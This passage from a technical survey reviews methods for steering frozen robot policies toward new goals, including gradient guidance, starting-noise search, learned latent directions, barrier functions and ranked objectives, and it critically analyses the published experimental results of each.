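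Steering depends on the policy's existing skills. When objects had moved, VG-Steer raised a newer GR00T policy's success rate from 0.5% to only 3.5%.

### One recorded run on a real arm

For the real-robot tests, Bucker and colleagues trained π0.5 on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag, then froze it. The guide's collection contained a single successful run by the same policy. The policy accepts language instructions, but its robot-specific training included only one instruction.

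They first moved the cable around the table, with 48 placements for each method. Success rose from 35% to 54%, and the whole gain came from moderately unfamiliar positions:

| Distance of the cable from its training positions | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 standard deviations | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 standard deviations | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| More than 4.5 standard deviations | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

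They then put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table together and named one of them in the instruction. The unsteered policy grasped the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials, and the steered policy did so once. Steering also raised the share of trials in which the named object ended up in the bag from 33% to 63%. The recorded run contained only a cable, so the guide transferred a cable-bagging movement to objects new to the task.

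Most of the remaining failures happened when the robot grasped or carried the object. The guide influences where the hand goes, but it cannot supply the skill of picking up a spoon. All three objects are long and thin, so a cable grasp was a reasonable starting point.

### Learning from a person's corrections

Sometimes what is wrong with a movement is hard to write down, but a person watching can take over and do it better. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns such interventions into a guide. Unlike the other guides in this section, this one requires training for each task. It also improves how the policy performs a task it already knows instead of giving it a new goal.

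The tasks were plugging in an Ethernet cable, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. For each task, Tang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations and froze it. They then recorded 50 episodes in which a person took over for a total of 2 to 5 seconds each, or two to four minutes of corrections per task. They paired each ten-step piece of a correction, $A^H$, with a chunk $A^R$ that the policy generated from the same starting situation.

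A small network $F(O, A)$ learns to score the person's action higher. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores:

$$P(A^H \text{ preferred to } A^R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(F(O,A^H)-F(O,A^R))/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how sharply the preference depends on the difference in scores. The sampler steers using Zhou and colleagues' method, but replaces the critic's gradient with the gradient of $F$.

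| Method | Average success on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 69% |
| Guidance by a critic trained on success and failure | 76% |
| Training the policy itself on the corrections | 84.5% |
| Guidance by the preference network | 90.5% |
| Best of 5 unguided chunks, chosen by the preference network | 92% |

With 200 trials per method, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 69% and 90.5%, but it could easily explain the gap between the last two rows. The corrections therefore produced a good score, but following its gradient worked no better than using it to select a chunk. The policy already plugged things in correctly more than two-thirds of the time, so the five candidates often included a good chunk.

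A network trained only to rank actions gave a poor gradient, so Tang and colleagues added two penalties during training. One limits the size of the gradient on the compared actions, and the other pushes the gradient towards zero near the actions in expert demonstrations, where the robot needs no correction. At the same guidance strength, removing the limit reduced success from 90.5% to 15%, and removing the push towards zero reduced it to 5%. Without either penalty, the robot was too unstable to test. Weaker guidance raised success only to 81% without the limit, 74.5% without the push towards zero, and 69% without either, which was no better than the frozen policy.

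### When the objective is wrong

Guidance steers the policy toward a wrong objective as strongly as toward a correct one, but the base policy can partly correct a small error if the guide is wide. In the two-bowl example, the robot should reach for the right-hand bowl, at $+1$, but the camera misjudges the bowl's position by a small distance. With a guide of width 0.5, the hand misses by 14% of that distance, because the policy's training pulls it back toward where bowls normally are, while with a width of 0.1 it misses by 80%.

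Picking the wrong object is much worse. If the VLM mistakenly labels the left bowl as the target, the guide of width 0.5 cuts the right bowl's share from 10% to about 0.01%. The policy does not correct this mistake, because reaching for the left bowl is also normal behaviour.

The experiments show a similar difference. When Song and colleagues added increasingly large random errors to the target position in simulation, success fell gradually from 64% to 44%. Errors in the depth image made obstacles appear larger. In the tap task, this reduced success from 72% to 48% but increased collision-free runs from 48% to 74%, because the robot kept further away from everything. For VG-Steer, replacing the simulator's object labels with a VLM's led to missed objects, wrong labels and imprecise positions. Average success on new tasks and moved objects fell from 37.5% to 24.7%, slightly below that of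 the unsteered policy.

Most simulated results for geometric guides therefore depend on near-perfect perception. Song and colleagues used the simulator's true depth and object positions. According to Bucker and colleagues, the published VLS code for LIBERO also takes its object outlines and labels from the simulator. The real-robot results are more reassuring because those systems had to find the objects themselves, but the scenes contained only a few distinct objects.

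Code written by a VLM can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *VLS* adjusts the guidance strength after each chunk by comparing the chunk's reward $R_t$ with the first chunk's reward $R_{\text{first}}$:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\max}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(1-\frac{R_t}{R_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

Guidance is meant to weaken as the robot makes progress. This works if rewards are positive. When the reward doubles, the strength drops from 0.50 to 0.27 of the maximum. But if the VLM writes the reward as minus a distance, which is a natural choice, halving the distance *raises* the strength to 0.62. Guidance would then be strongest during the final grasp, when the policy's skill matters most. VG-Steer leaves less room for such errors because its VLM mainly chooses from a fixed list of relations and the loss always has the same form.

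Checks based on the guide's objective cannot detect that the objective itself is wrong. VG-Steer's step-size search rejects any correction that increases the guide's loss, but when the objective targets the wrong object, moving towards that object reduces the loss. A useful check would need separate evidence, such as from a second model that uses the image to check whether the hand is approaching the mug.

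Even a guide with correct labels can do harm when the policy does not need help. With the simulator's labels, VG-Steer lowered success from 83% to 66% when objects were altered and from 92% to 75% when the instruction was reworded. Averaged over all four kinds of change, the robot did slightly better with no steering. VG-Steer limits the damage by activating a relation only when the hand comes within 15 centimetres of the relevant object, but grasping also happens within that distance. Tang and colleagues' penalty near expert actions addresses the problem more directly because the guide learns where to leave the policy alone. A hand-written formula lacks this information, so someone has to decide separately when to apply it.

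## Goals that are rare in or absent from the training data

The three grades of unseen goal depend on what the training data contain. The policy's density $p(A \mid O)$ gives a related division, based on what steering has to do in a particular scene. Steering *reselects* when the policy already produces the right action chunk in that scene, even if only occasionally. It *recombines* when the right chunk is very unlikely in that scene but ordinary in others, such as a reach to a far corner that demonstrators made only when the nearest object was there. It would *invent* if the right chunk were unlikely in every scene, such as a new way of gripping.

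### The price of a rare outcome

Because guidance aims at the product of policy and objective, an action with zero probability under the policy stays at zero. For actions that are merely rare, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering has to move the policy. It is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over samples from the steered distribution $q$, in units called nats. Let $S$ be a set of outcomes, such as "the hand reaches the right bowl", with probability $P$ under the policy. If every steered sample falls in $S$, then

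$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{P} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_S) \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{P}$$

where $p_S$ is the policy restricted to $S$ and rescaled. The cheapest way to make an outcome certain is thus to keep the policy's own successes and discard the rest. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, this costs 4.6 nats.

Ranking needs many samples when $P$ is small. It can succeed only if at least one of the $n$ samples reaches $S$, which has probability $1-(1-P)^n$. When $P$ is 1%, 32 samples have a 27.5% chance of including a success, and a 90% chance takes 230 samples.

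With gradient guidance, a rarer goal requires a larger energy gap rather than more samples. If successes have an energy lower than failures by $\Delta E$, sampling from the product of the policy and $e^{-E}$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\Delta E}$. Raising a 1% outcome to 99% therefore takes a gap of 9.2. If the outcome is ten times rarer, ranking needs about ten times as many samples, but guidance needs a gap only 2.3 larger. This is the best argument for guidance over ranking when a behaviour is rare, but it assumes exact guidance. Clean-estimate guidance is too weak once the policy has almost settled on the wrong bowl.

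A policy's success rate at a task is a bad estimate of $P$, because a task takes many decisions. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices and the policy gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, but sampling five chunks at every decision and picking the best raises its success rate to 53%. If the same one-in-a-million rate comes from a single decision, picking the best of five raises it only to five in a million. An unsteered success rate of 0% is compatible with both cases.

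### Past the edge of the demonstrations

Suppose the two-bowl policy's goal is at $g=3$, well beyond the right-hand bowl at $+1$. A guide of width 0.5 moves the right-hand mode only to 1.28, within the normal spread of the demonstrations. A guide of width 0.1 moves it to 2.6, close to the goal, but the original mode's density there is $e^{-32}$ of its peak. The KL divergence from the original policy is then about 35 nats, equivalent to making a one-in-$10^{15}$ outcome certain.

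A trained network still returns a prediction there, as it does for any input, but its training gives no reason to expect that prediction to be accurate. At a noise level of 0.1, the noisy training samples around the right-hand bowl have a standard deviation of 0.22, so 2.6 is seven standard deviations from their centre. A million samples would almost certainly include none that far out. The correct score at that point is a strong pull back towards the bowl. If the network returned only half that pull, the hand would end up at 2.78 instead of 2.6.

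That error can do harm even though it brings the hand closer to the goal. A real action chunk also contains the wrist angle, the gripper opening and the timing of each movement. A guide that scores only the hand's position does not control these, so they come from a network that is extrapolating. The hand can arrive in the right place in a posture from which it cannot grasp anything, and the next camera image will then be unfamiliar to the network too.

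### A light switch with 1% of its demonstrations

To test rare behaviour on the simulated desk, Du and Song trained base policies with between 1% and 80% of the original demonstrations of switching on the light. With only 1% of those demonstrations, DynaGuide switched the light on in 40% of trials. Ranking with the same dynamics model did worse whenever light-switching demonstrations were scarce.

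If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a suitable chunk, the ranking method's five draws include one about 5% of the time, so a larger batch would probably have narrowed the gap. But the behaviour was rarer than 1% in the recordings. Du and Song sorted them into 14 behaviours, and if these were originally equally common, about one recording in 1,300 still showed the light going on.

The test was easier in two other respects. Only the base policy trained on the reduced data, while the dynamics model trained on the full set. The base policy also kept every demonstration of switching the light *off*, which presumably taught it to reach for the same switch. Training a policy with no switch-on demonstrations would have tested recombination, but Du and Song did not do this. The result is good evidence for reselecting a rare behaviour, because the base policy takes no goal and the averages cover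 six policies trained on different splits of the data.

### Choosing the starting noise

Guidance changes the denoising steps, while several other methods change only the starting noise. In a flow-matching policy, or a diffusion policy whose sampler adds no fresh noise, the observation $O$ and the starting noise $w$ determine the action chunk, $A = f(O, w)$, so these methods can choose the action by choosing $w$.

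*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise $w$. In its method, DSRL, a small network takes the scene as input and outputs $w$, the frozen policy turns $w$ into a chunk of actions, and the robot executes the chunk and collects a reward. From these rewards, the small network learns which noise to choose. Training it requires neither gradients through the base policy nor access to the policy's weights.

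A variant of DSRL uses two critics to exploit the fact that many different noises lead to nearly the same action. The first learns the value of actions. The second learns the value of noises by training on random ones to match the first critic's value for the action the policy produces from each. A single attempt on the robot therefore gives information about every noise that would have produced a similar movement. On one simulated task, this halved the practice needed.

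A policy trained on ten demonstrations controlled a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. DSRL raised the policy's success from 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10 after about 40 practice episodes. A standard reinforcement-learning method that started from the same demonstrations never succeeded. DSRL also improved the language-conditioned policy π0 at switching on a toaster, from 5 of 20 successful trials to 18 of 20 after 80 episodes.

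The more revealing results come from ten simulated tasks with no practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a goal-free flow policy on recorded behaviour, froze it, and then trained the noise-choosing network on the same recordings with rewards added. The frozen policy succeeded 3% of the time on one task and never on the other nine. When the network chose the noise, success averaged 38% across the ten tasks and rose from 0% to 88% on one manipulation task. That increase is hard to explain unless the policy already made the right movements fairly likely at most decisions but rarely combined them in sequence, as in the 20-choice example.

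Two of the ten tasks stayed at 0%: a giant maze for a four-legged robot, and a puzzle. Other methods that trained a new policy on the same recordings reached 27% and 16% on these. So the recordings contained useful information that the search over starting noise could not get out of the frozen policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL with demonstrations of varying quality and concluded that it works as long as the base policy shows some task-solving behaviour.

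*Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar condition: the policy has already learned every movement the task needs, and failures come from selecting, timing or combining movements badly. Its method, ZPRL, compresses the policy's internal summary of the scene into a few numbers, typically 8 to 32, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust them while the policy stays frozen. ZPRL raised average success on four real tasks by 33.7 percentage points.

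Both methods need rewards for each new goal, and they usually also need practice on the robot. They show what a frozen policy contains, but they do not let a user name a goal and have the robot pursue it immediately.

### Running the flow backwards

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, find a starting noise without reinforcement learning. They begin with a crude idea of the right movement:

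1. A person or a VLM picks a rough direction for the hand, such as "left", or leaves this decision to the policy, for instance during a grasp.
2. A program turns the direction into a reference chunk that moves the hand in a straight line.
3. The method runs the flow backwards from this chunk to a noise, using $A^{\tau-\delta} = A^\tau - \delta\,v_\theta(A^\tau, O)$.
4. It runs the policy forwards from that noise in the normal way, and the robot executes the result.

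With infinitely small steps, the forward run would retrace the backward one and return the crude reference unchanged. The refinement comes from numerical error, which tends to push the chunk towards actions that are likely under the policy. In the two-bowl example, with a policy trained only on the right-hand bowl at $+1$, a reference at 0 comes back as 0.41 if both runs take 10 steps, but as 0.05 if they take 100. Tang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in a small artificial problem and chose 10 steps.

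The main tests of Flow Reversal Steering used the language-conditioned π0.5 on simulated household tasks absent from its robot training. On the 62 hardest, directions from a VLM raised success from 4.5% to 11.1%. Across all the test sets, the unsteered policy succeeded at most 2% of the time on 42 tasks. Flow Reversal Steering raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of these, while picking the best of 16 action chunks did so on only 3. This difference would be expected if suitable chunks are too rare for ranking to find.

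Better reference actions helped only partly. Tang and colleagues took references from a second policy trained on these tasks, which by itself succeeds 93% of the time on the 62 hard tasks. After the frozen policy was run backward to convert these actions to noise and forward to turn the noise back into actions, success was only 33.7%. The frozen policy evidently makes many good actions worse. Actions from outside its training data also map to larger noises, which random sampling would rarely produce, so unfamiliar movements are still hard to produce by steering through the initial noise.

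A follow-up gives clearer evidence about where the skill comes from. For each of six tasks on a real robot, a person steered with direction keys until ten attempts had succeeded. Tang and colleagues then trained a small network, in under a minute, to output the noises from those attempts. When this network chose the noise, the average success rate was 60 percentage points higher than the unsteered policy's. A small network trained on the same attempts to output the robot's actions failed completely. This suggests that the movements came from the frozen policy, because ten attempts were enough to learn which of them to use but far too few to learn them from scratch.

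### Pushing inside the network

Changing the starting noise has little effect on the actions of a confident policy. In the two-bowl example, the spread around each bowl is 0.2, so changing the starting noise by 1 moves the action by only 0.2. Moving the hand from the right-hand bowl to 2.6 takes a noise of 8, whose density is $e^{-32}$ times the peak density, the same factor calculated above. Real policies can be much more confident. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a unit change in π0.5's starting noise moves each number in the action chunk by about 0.001 on average.

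They also measured coverage on 205 decisions at which π0.5 was failing. For each, they estimated the probability that random starting noise would bring the hand within 2 centimetres of a target at most 6 centimetres away. The median probability was about $10^{-22}$. At that probability, making the outcome certain requires at least 51 nats, and no realistic number of samples would include it.

Their alternative, Contrastive Direction Steering, acts at every denoising step. Inside the policy's network, a long list of numbers $\mathbf h$ represents the actions being generated. The method adds a weighted sum of fixed offsets, called directions:

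$$\mathbf h \leftarrow \mathbf h + \sum_k \alpha_k \mathbf b_k$$

The directions $\mathbf b_k$ come from existing demonstrations, without goal labels. Training applies candidate offsets to many recorded scenes and compares how they change the predicted velocity. It favours offsets whose effects are consistent across scenes and distinct from one another. After training, Gökmen and colleagues measure how far each of the 64 directions moves the hand.

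At run time, the target position determines the strengths $\alpha_k$. The simpler version picks the one direction whose measured effect best matches the required move. The stronger version takes two gradient steps on the strengths to bring the predicted hand position closer to the target. These steps can only mix directions whose effects were consistent across scenes, whereas the gradient in ordinary guidance changes the action chunk itself and can push it anywhere.

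A toy problem shows what this gains. Gökmen and colleagues trained a small policy on demonstrations that always reached for the nearer of two objects, whatever the instruction said. They then named the farther one and supplied a target position on the way to it:

| Method | Reached the target |
|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 0.3% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 3.0% |
| Flow Reversal Steering | 1.0% |
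| Searching for the starting noise, 100 steps | 25.0% |
| Searching for the starting noise, 1,000 steps | 89.7% |
| Learned directions, 2 steps | 88.0% |

The long noise search found the right action, but the noises it used would come up only about once in $10^{29}$ random draws. This toy problem was designed so that reaching for the farther object requires recombining what the policy had learned. The policy had learned to reach every part of the table, but never past a nearer object.

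On the robot tasks, all the steered methods below received the true position of the target from the simulator. The base policy is the language-conditioned π0.5. The first column covers the 62 hard tasks from Tang and colleagues' tests, and the second averages results over four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO.

| Method | 62 unfamiliar tasks | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 5.3% | 58.9% |
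| Flow Reversal Steering | 7.2% | 58.8% |
| Hand moves straight to the target, then the policy takes over | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| Random directions | 4.9% | 58.7% |
| One learned direction | 17.4% | 58.8% |
| Mixture of learned directions | 20.6% | 63.8% |

In the third row, a straight-line controller with no learned skill drives the hand to within 8 centimetres of the target and then lets π0.5 continue. This achieves about three-quarters of the gain on the unfamiliar tasks. Much of the apparent hidden skill is therefore knowing where to go, followed by a grasp the policy could already do. The controller does badly on LIBERO-PRO, where the way the policy approaches an object evidently matters more.

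The LIBERO-PRO average also combines gains and losses. Steering with mixed directions raised success from 27% to 46% when objects had moved and from 26% to 52% on new tasks. As with the geometric guides, steering made results worse where the policy already did well. Success fell from 87% to 73% when only the objects' appearance changed and from 96% to 84% when only the wording changed.

In Gökmen and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the unsteered policy scored 32%, Flow Reversal Steering 45% and their own method 79%. Each method had 41 to 47 trials, with half credit for partial success. One of them scored the trials knowing which method was running, although scoring bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. They did not compare their method with ordinary gradient guidance towards the same target, so it is unclear how much the learned directions add beyond that guidance.

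### Familiar movements in unfamiliar places

Gökmen and colleagues prove that adding directions leaves actions of zero probability at zero, and conclude that their method reuses movements without inventing any. The conclusion is probably right, but the proof supports it only weakly. A smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise normally gives every action some density, however small, so the proof applies to hardly any actions. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps, and strengths that do not depend on the starting noise. Neither assumption holds for the stronger version of the method.

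For 48 action chunks, the log-densities under the steered and unsteered policies typically differed by 1,675 nats, and the steered movements were practically impossible under the unsteered policy in those scenes. They still worked often enough, because the policy makes similar movements in *other* scenes and the same network generates them all. The coverage argument therefore matters little in practice. It limits what exact guidance can do with $p(A \mid O)$ in the scene at hand, but it does not rule out the generalisation by the network that recombination depends on.

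The evidence for recombination is moderately good, and it comes from quite different methods. Diffuser's V-shaped paths were an early sign. In a toy world where a dot has to touch a square of a requested colour, Du and Song placed the squares closer together than in training, or put the target behind three nearer squares. The dot went to the nearer squares without guidance, but with guidance it reliably passed between them to the right one. The main weakness is that even the best method in the table above fails in about four-fifths of its attempts on unfamiliar tasks. The language-conditioned policies also had very large training sets, so it is hard to be sure that a movement was a new combination.

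Du and Song's experiment with a computer mouse comes closest to testing invention. They ran the downloaded cup-and-saucer policy with a red cup and a black mouse placed at equal distances from the gripper. They also trained the dynamics model on 3,648 recordings of people moving computer mice. The policy tends to go left, so they put the mouse on the right. Guidance doubled the number of times the robot went for the mouse, although it still went for the cup more often.

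Steering doubled the number of trials in which the policy reached for the mouse, so the unsteered policy must already have reached for it sometimes, even though its training data contains no computer mouse. Each policy was also tested in only 20 trials. If the count exactly doubled and the steered policy still reached for the cup more often, the largest possible increase was from 4 trials to 8. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

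Du and Song counted an attempted grasp as a success because they did not expect this policy to be able to pick up a mouse. Their experiment therefore shows, at most, that the policy can make a familiar reach towards an unfamiliar object. *VLS* had partial success with an unseen mug. The robot did grasp the mug, but other mugs need much the same grip. None of these experiments produced a grip or other contact skill that the demonstrations clearly lacked.

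## Long tasks, hard constraints and the time guidance takes

A policy that can produce every movement a task needs may still fail under guidance, because the guide scores one action chunk at a time. A chunk covers at most a few seconds of motion, and putting a bowl away takes longer.

### The bowl and the closed microwave

Suppose a robot holds a bowl 40 centimetres from the middle of a microwave with its door shut. The guide's energy is $E = d^2/2w^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the bowl to the middle of the microwave and $w$ is 10 centimetres. Without guidance, the policy puts the bowl down nine times in ten to free its hand for the door. One time in ten, it carries the bowl 10 centimetres forward instead.

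Putting the bowl down leaves the energy at 8, while carrying it forward lowers the energy to 4.5. Guidance therefore multiplies the odds of carrying it forward by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33, so the robot now carries it forward 79% of the time. After a second such chunk, the bowl is pressing against the door, and the gradient still points straight ahead.

Even exact guidance would make this mistake, because distance to the final goal is a poor score for any chunk except the last. A better score is the probability that the whole task succeeds after this chunk, the kind of average over futures that Jiang and colleagues use in their derivation. If opening the door first leads to success 80% of the time and pushing the bowl at it 2% of the time, opening the door scores 40 times higher. A critic can learn this score from practice at the task, but a distance formula does not include it. Using distance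 can also make the robot skip a step. If the energy measures the hand's position instead of the bowl's, the hand may reach the microwave while the bowl is still on the table.

*VLS* addresses this problem by having a VLM write a separate reward for each stage of the task. For the bowl, the stages might be pulling the door handle, grasping the bowl and placing it inside. Only the current stage's reward steers the policy, so guidance doesn't pull the bowl towards the microwave while the door is shut. Within a stage, guidance is meant to weaken as the reward rises above its value for the stage's first chunk.

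The system compares each chunk's reward with two thresholds. If the reward rises above the upper one, the system prepares to advance to the next stage, and if it falls below the lower one, the system prepares to steer harder towards the current stage. In between, it changes nothing. Before any change, the VLM interprets what happened and either picks the next reward or keeps the current one with a new guidance strength. The two-threshold design comes from the Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit that switches on at one voltage and off at a lower one, so that a signal wavering around a single value does not make it switch back and forth.

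This rule uses a reward calculated from the planned chunk, so a plan that pulls the handle perfectly scores well even if the gripper then slips off, and the VLM has to detect the slip. The rule also has no step for returning to the first stage if the door swings shut while the robot fetches the bowl. How much the stages help is unknown, because the ablation in *VLS* removed other parts of the method but not the stages. Even the full method gained little on long tasks.

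### Why guidance cannot forbid a collision

Guidance samples from the policy's distribution multiplied by $e^{-E}$, which is never zero for a finite energy $E$. Suppose 20% of unguided chunks hit an obstacle and a collision adds 5 to the energy. Exact guidance then lowers the collision rate to 0.17% per chunk. Over a task of 20 independent chunks, the robot still has a 3.3% chance of hitting something. An infinite energy would rule out collisions, but it has no usable gradient. In practice, the approximations at noisy steps add further errors.

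Control theory has an older tool for this, the barrier function. It is a function $b(x)$ that is positive where the state $x$ is allowed, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The controller must satisfy

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

If $b$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha = 2$ per second, a hand 10 centimetres away may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second, and a hand 1 centimetre away at up to 2 centimetres per second. This guarantees that the hand never crosses the wall, provided that it starts on the allowed side, $b$ describes the actual wall and the condition holds at every instant.

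*SafeDiffuser* (2023) brought barrier functions into diffusion planning, and *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) cites it as an example of building constraints into the generative process. In *SafeDiffuser*, $x$ is the plan and $t$ is denoising time. A plan starts as noise, which often violates the constraint. The condition above only makes that violation shrink exponentially, so a plan needs a stricter condition to become valid before denoising ends. Even then, the guarantee covers the plan but not the robot's execution of it.

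### An optimiser inside the denoising steps

Some samplers add fresh random noise $\omega$ at each step, $x_{k-1} = \mu_\theta(x_k, k) + \sigma_k\,\omega$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the network's own prediction. Bodmer, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Policies in Physics*, replace the random $\omega$ with a correction $\delta_k$ that an optimiser chooses. It solves for all the steps together:

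$$\min\;\tfrac12\sum_k \|\delta_k\|^2 + \sum_k \beta_k J(x_k) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad J(x_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ measures how far a sample is from being feasible, for instance how far a grasp lies outside the arm's reach, and $\beta_k$ sets its weight at step $k$. The first term is the negative log-probability of the corrections under the sampler's Gaussian noise, up to a constant. The optimiser therefore searches for the most probable noise that leads to a feasible result, which keeps the sample close to what the model learned.

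If the solver succeeds, the finished sample satisfies $J \le \varepsilon$. The problem is nonconvex, so the solver may fail even when a solution exists, and Bodmer and colleagues report occasional failures. The guarantee also depends on how accurate $J$ is, and in their main test $J$ is a small neural network that estimates reachability.

That test used a diffusion model that proposes grasps for a five-fingered hand without knowing which arm will carry the hand. Bodmer and colleagues adapted it to two arms, the Dynaarm and the Franka, with 1,200 grasps for each method:

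| Method | Reachable, Dynaarm | Successful, Dynaarm | Reachable, Franka | Successful, Franka | Time per sample, Dynaarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto reachable grasps at every step | 99.9% | 23.7% | 100% | 37.4% | 0.08 s |
| Gradient guidance | 99.3% | 58.8% | 97.9% | 50.9% | 0.08 s |
| Optimiser, reachability as a penalty | 95.8% | 63.5% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 3.6 s |
| Optimiser, reachability as a hard constraint | 96.4% | 69.8% | 99.8% | 71.0% | 5.5 s |

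On the Dynaarm, the optimiser's "hard" constraint left more grasps out of reach than gradient guidance did, but the optimiser's grasps held the object more often. Projection produced reachable grasps, but most of them failed.

A second experiment added obstacles. Bodmer and colleagues penalised collisions, because a hard constraint would have restricted the search too much. On the Franka, 12.5% to 27.5% of the optimiser's grasps still collided, depending on the scene, compared with 0% to 30% for gradient guidance. But the optimiser produced successful, collision-free grasps 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 18% to 23% for gradient guidance, which often moved the hand away from both the obstacles and the object. Each method had only 40 grasps per scene, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

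Bodmer and colleagues also found a loophole when they steered a camera-based policy towards movements that an arm can track. The easiest way to reduce tracking error is to slow the movements, even when the task needs speed. They therefore first let the controller shift its commands slightly to follow the original movement, then penalise only the remaining error. A faster solver, without hard constraints, took about 0.3 seconds per chunk. It raised pick-and-place success from 26% to 42% on the Dynaarm and from 44% to 67% on the Franka, but made no clear difference to opening a drawer.

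### Putting objectives in order

When two objectives conflict, adding their energies fixes the trade-off between them, so a weight that works on a short route can fail on a long one. Suppose a delivery robot has a penalty of 1 for each metre of lawn it crosses and 10 for a kerb that it cannot climb. It will cross 8 metres of lawn, but if the lawn is 30 metres, it will head for the kerb and get stuck.

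Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, rank the objectives instead. Let $g$ be the cost that matters most, such as the risk of getting stuck, and $f$ a preference such as staying off lawns. Each update moves the plan against the direction

$$d = \nabla f + \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2},\,0\right)$$

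where $\phi = \min(\alpha g,\ \beta\|\nabla g\|^2)$ is the decrease in $g$ that the method demands, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If following the preference already lowers $g$ enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise $\lambda$ is just large enough to meet the demand. If $\nabla f = (3, 0)$, $\nabla g = (-1, 1)$ and $\phi = 0$, then $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = (1.5, 1.5)$, which leaves $g$ unchanged. Simply adding the two gradients would give $(2, 1)$, and $g$ would rise.

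To first order, small steps are guaranteed not to increase $g$, but $g$ may never reach zero. The guarantee depends on a correct cost function and an accurate prediction of where an action takes the robot. For the language-conditioned policy π0, adding up the commanded hand movements predicted 315 millimetres of travel, but the arm moved 98, so Jia and How had to calibrate the prediction first.

The method then uses the same ranking to pick one of 16 candidate plans. It first keeps the candidates whose $g$ is close to the best, then those with the best $f$, and then those that make the most progress. A plan eliminated because of $g$ stays eliminated even if it avoids more lawn than the remaining plans.

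The main test had 60 simulated deliveries, repeated three times. The policy, NavDP, takes the destination as an input, so it is not goal-free, but it had not been trained to avoid lawns.

| Method | Deliveries completed, of 60 | Lawn crossed per delivery | Failures at steps too high to climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.3 | 9.2 m | 12.0 |
| Ranked selection only | 48.0 | 7.0 m | 9.0 |
| Weighted sum, three best settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.3–6.8 m | 5.7–8.3 |
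| Ranked steering and selection | 56.0 | 2.6 m | 2.0 |

This made the robot's routes longer, 37 metres on average instead of 27. Jia and How applied the updates to finished plans because later denoising steps partly undid earlier corrections. With π0 on household tasks, they steered after every step, and a well-tuned weighted sum did equally well. They had expected this because costs vary much less between short tasks.

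Ranking made tuning easier even where it did not raise the best score. In another test, a diffusion policy had to move a rod past six posts through gaps that the guide specified. Ranked steering succeeded every time for any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1,000, while a weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tried. When Jia and How made the steps four times larger, success with ranked steering fell from 100% to 75%, a kind of failure that a first-order guarantee allows.

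Ranking does not solve the problem of the closed microwave. In three of the 180 steered deliveries, the robot avoided one penalty after another, with each step looking good locally, until it reached a dead end below a pavement it could not climb.

### The wait for each chunk

The delays above matter because obstacles can move while the robot computes. In Jiang and colleagues' obstacle tests, the robot waited about 0.73 seconds for a guided diffusion policy to compute each chunk of eight actions, or 92 milliseconds per action. An obstacle moving at 20 centimetres per second covers about 15 centimetres in that time. The robot then executes the chunk without checking whether the obstacle has moved again.

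The streaming policy takes only 11 to 18 milliseconds to produce each guided action, and the guide uses the obstacle's latest position every time. The base policy's observation of the scene stays fixed until the next chunk, so within a chunk only the guide responds to the obstacle's movement.

In Push-T, Jiang and colleagues tried obstacles that crossed the robot's path once, swung back and forth across it, or chased the robot's hand:

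| Method | Crossing | Swinging | Chasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion policy, in chunks | 72% | 38% | 12% |
| Guided flow-matching policy, in chunks | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| Streaming, simple repulsion | 64% | 54% | 30% |
| Streaming, simulated continuations | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| Streaming, collision-risk critic | 76% | 68% | 30% |

Even simple repulsion succeeded more than twice as often as the chunked policies against the chasing obstacle, so fast reaction mattered more there than the quality of the guide. Reacting within a chunk did not help against the crossing obstacle. The flow-matching policy needed only about 62 milliseconds per chunk, so it could have replanned more often than every eight actions, which would have made a tougher comparison.

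On a real arm with fast-moving obstacles, the chunked diffusion policy succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, and the streaming policy with a critic succeeded in 13 of 20. Reacting quickly does not resolve conflicts between objectives, though. In simulated lifting tasks, the push away from an overhead obstacle sometimes cancelled the lift, and the object stayed on the table.

### When one step is enough

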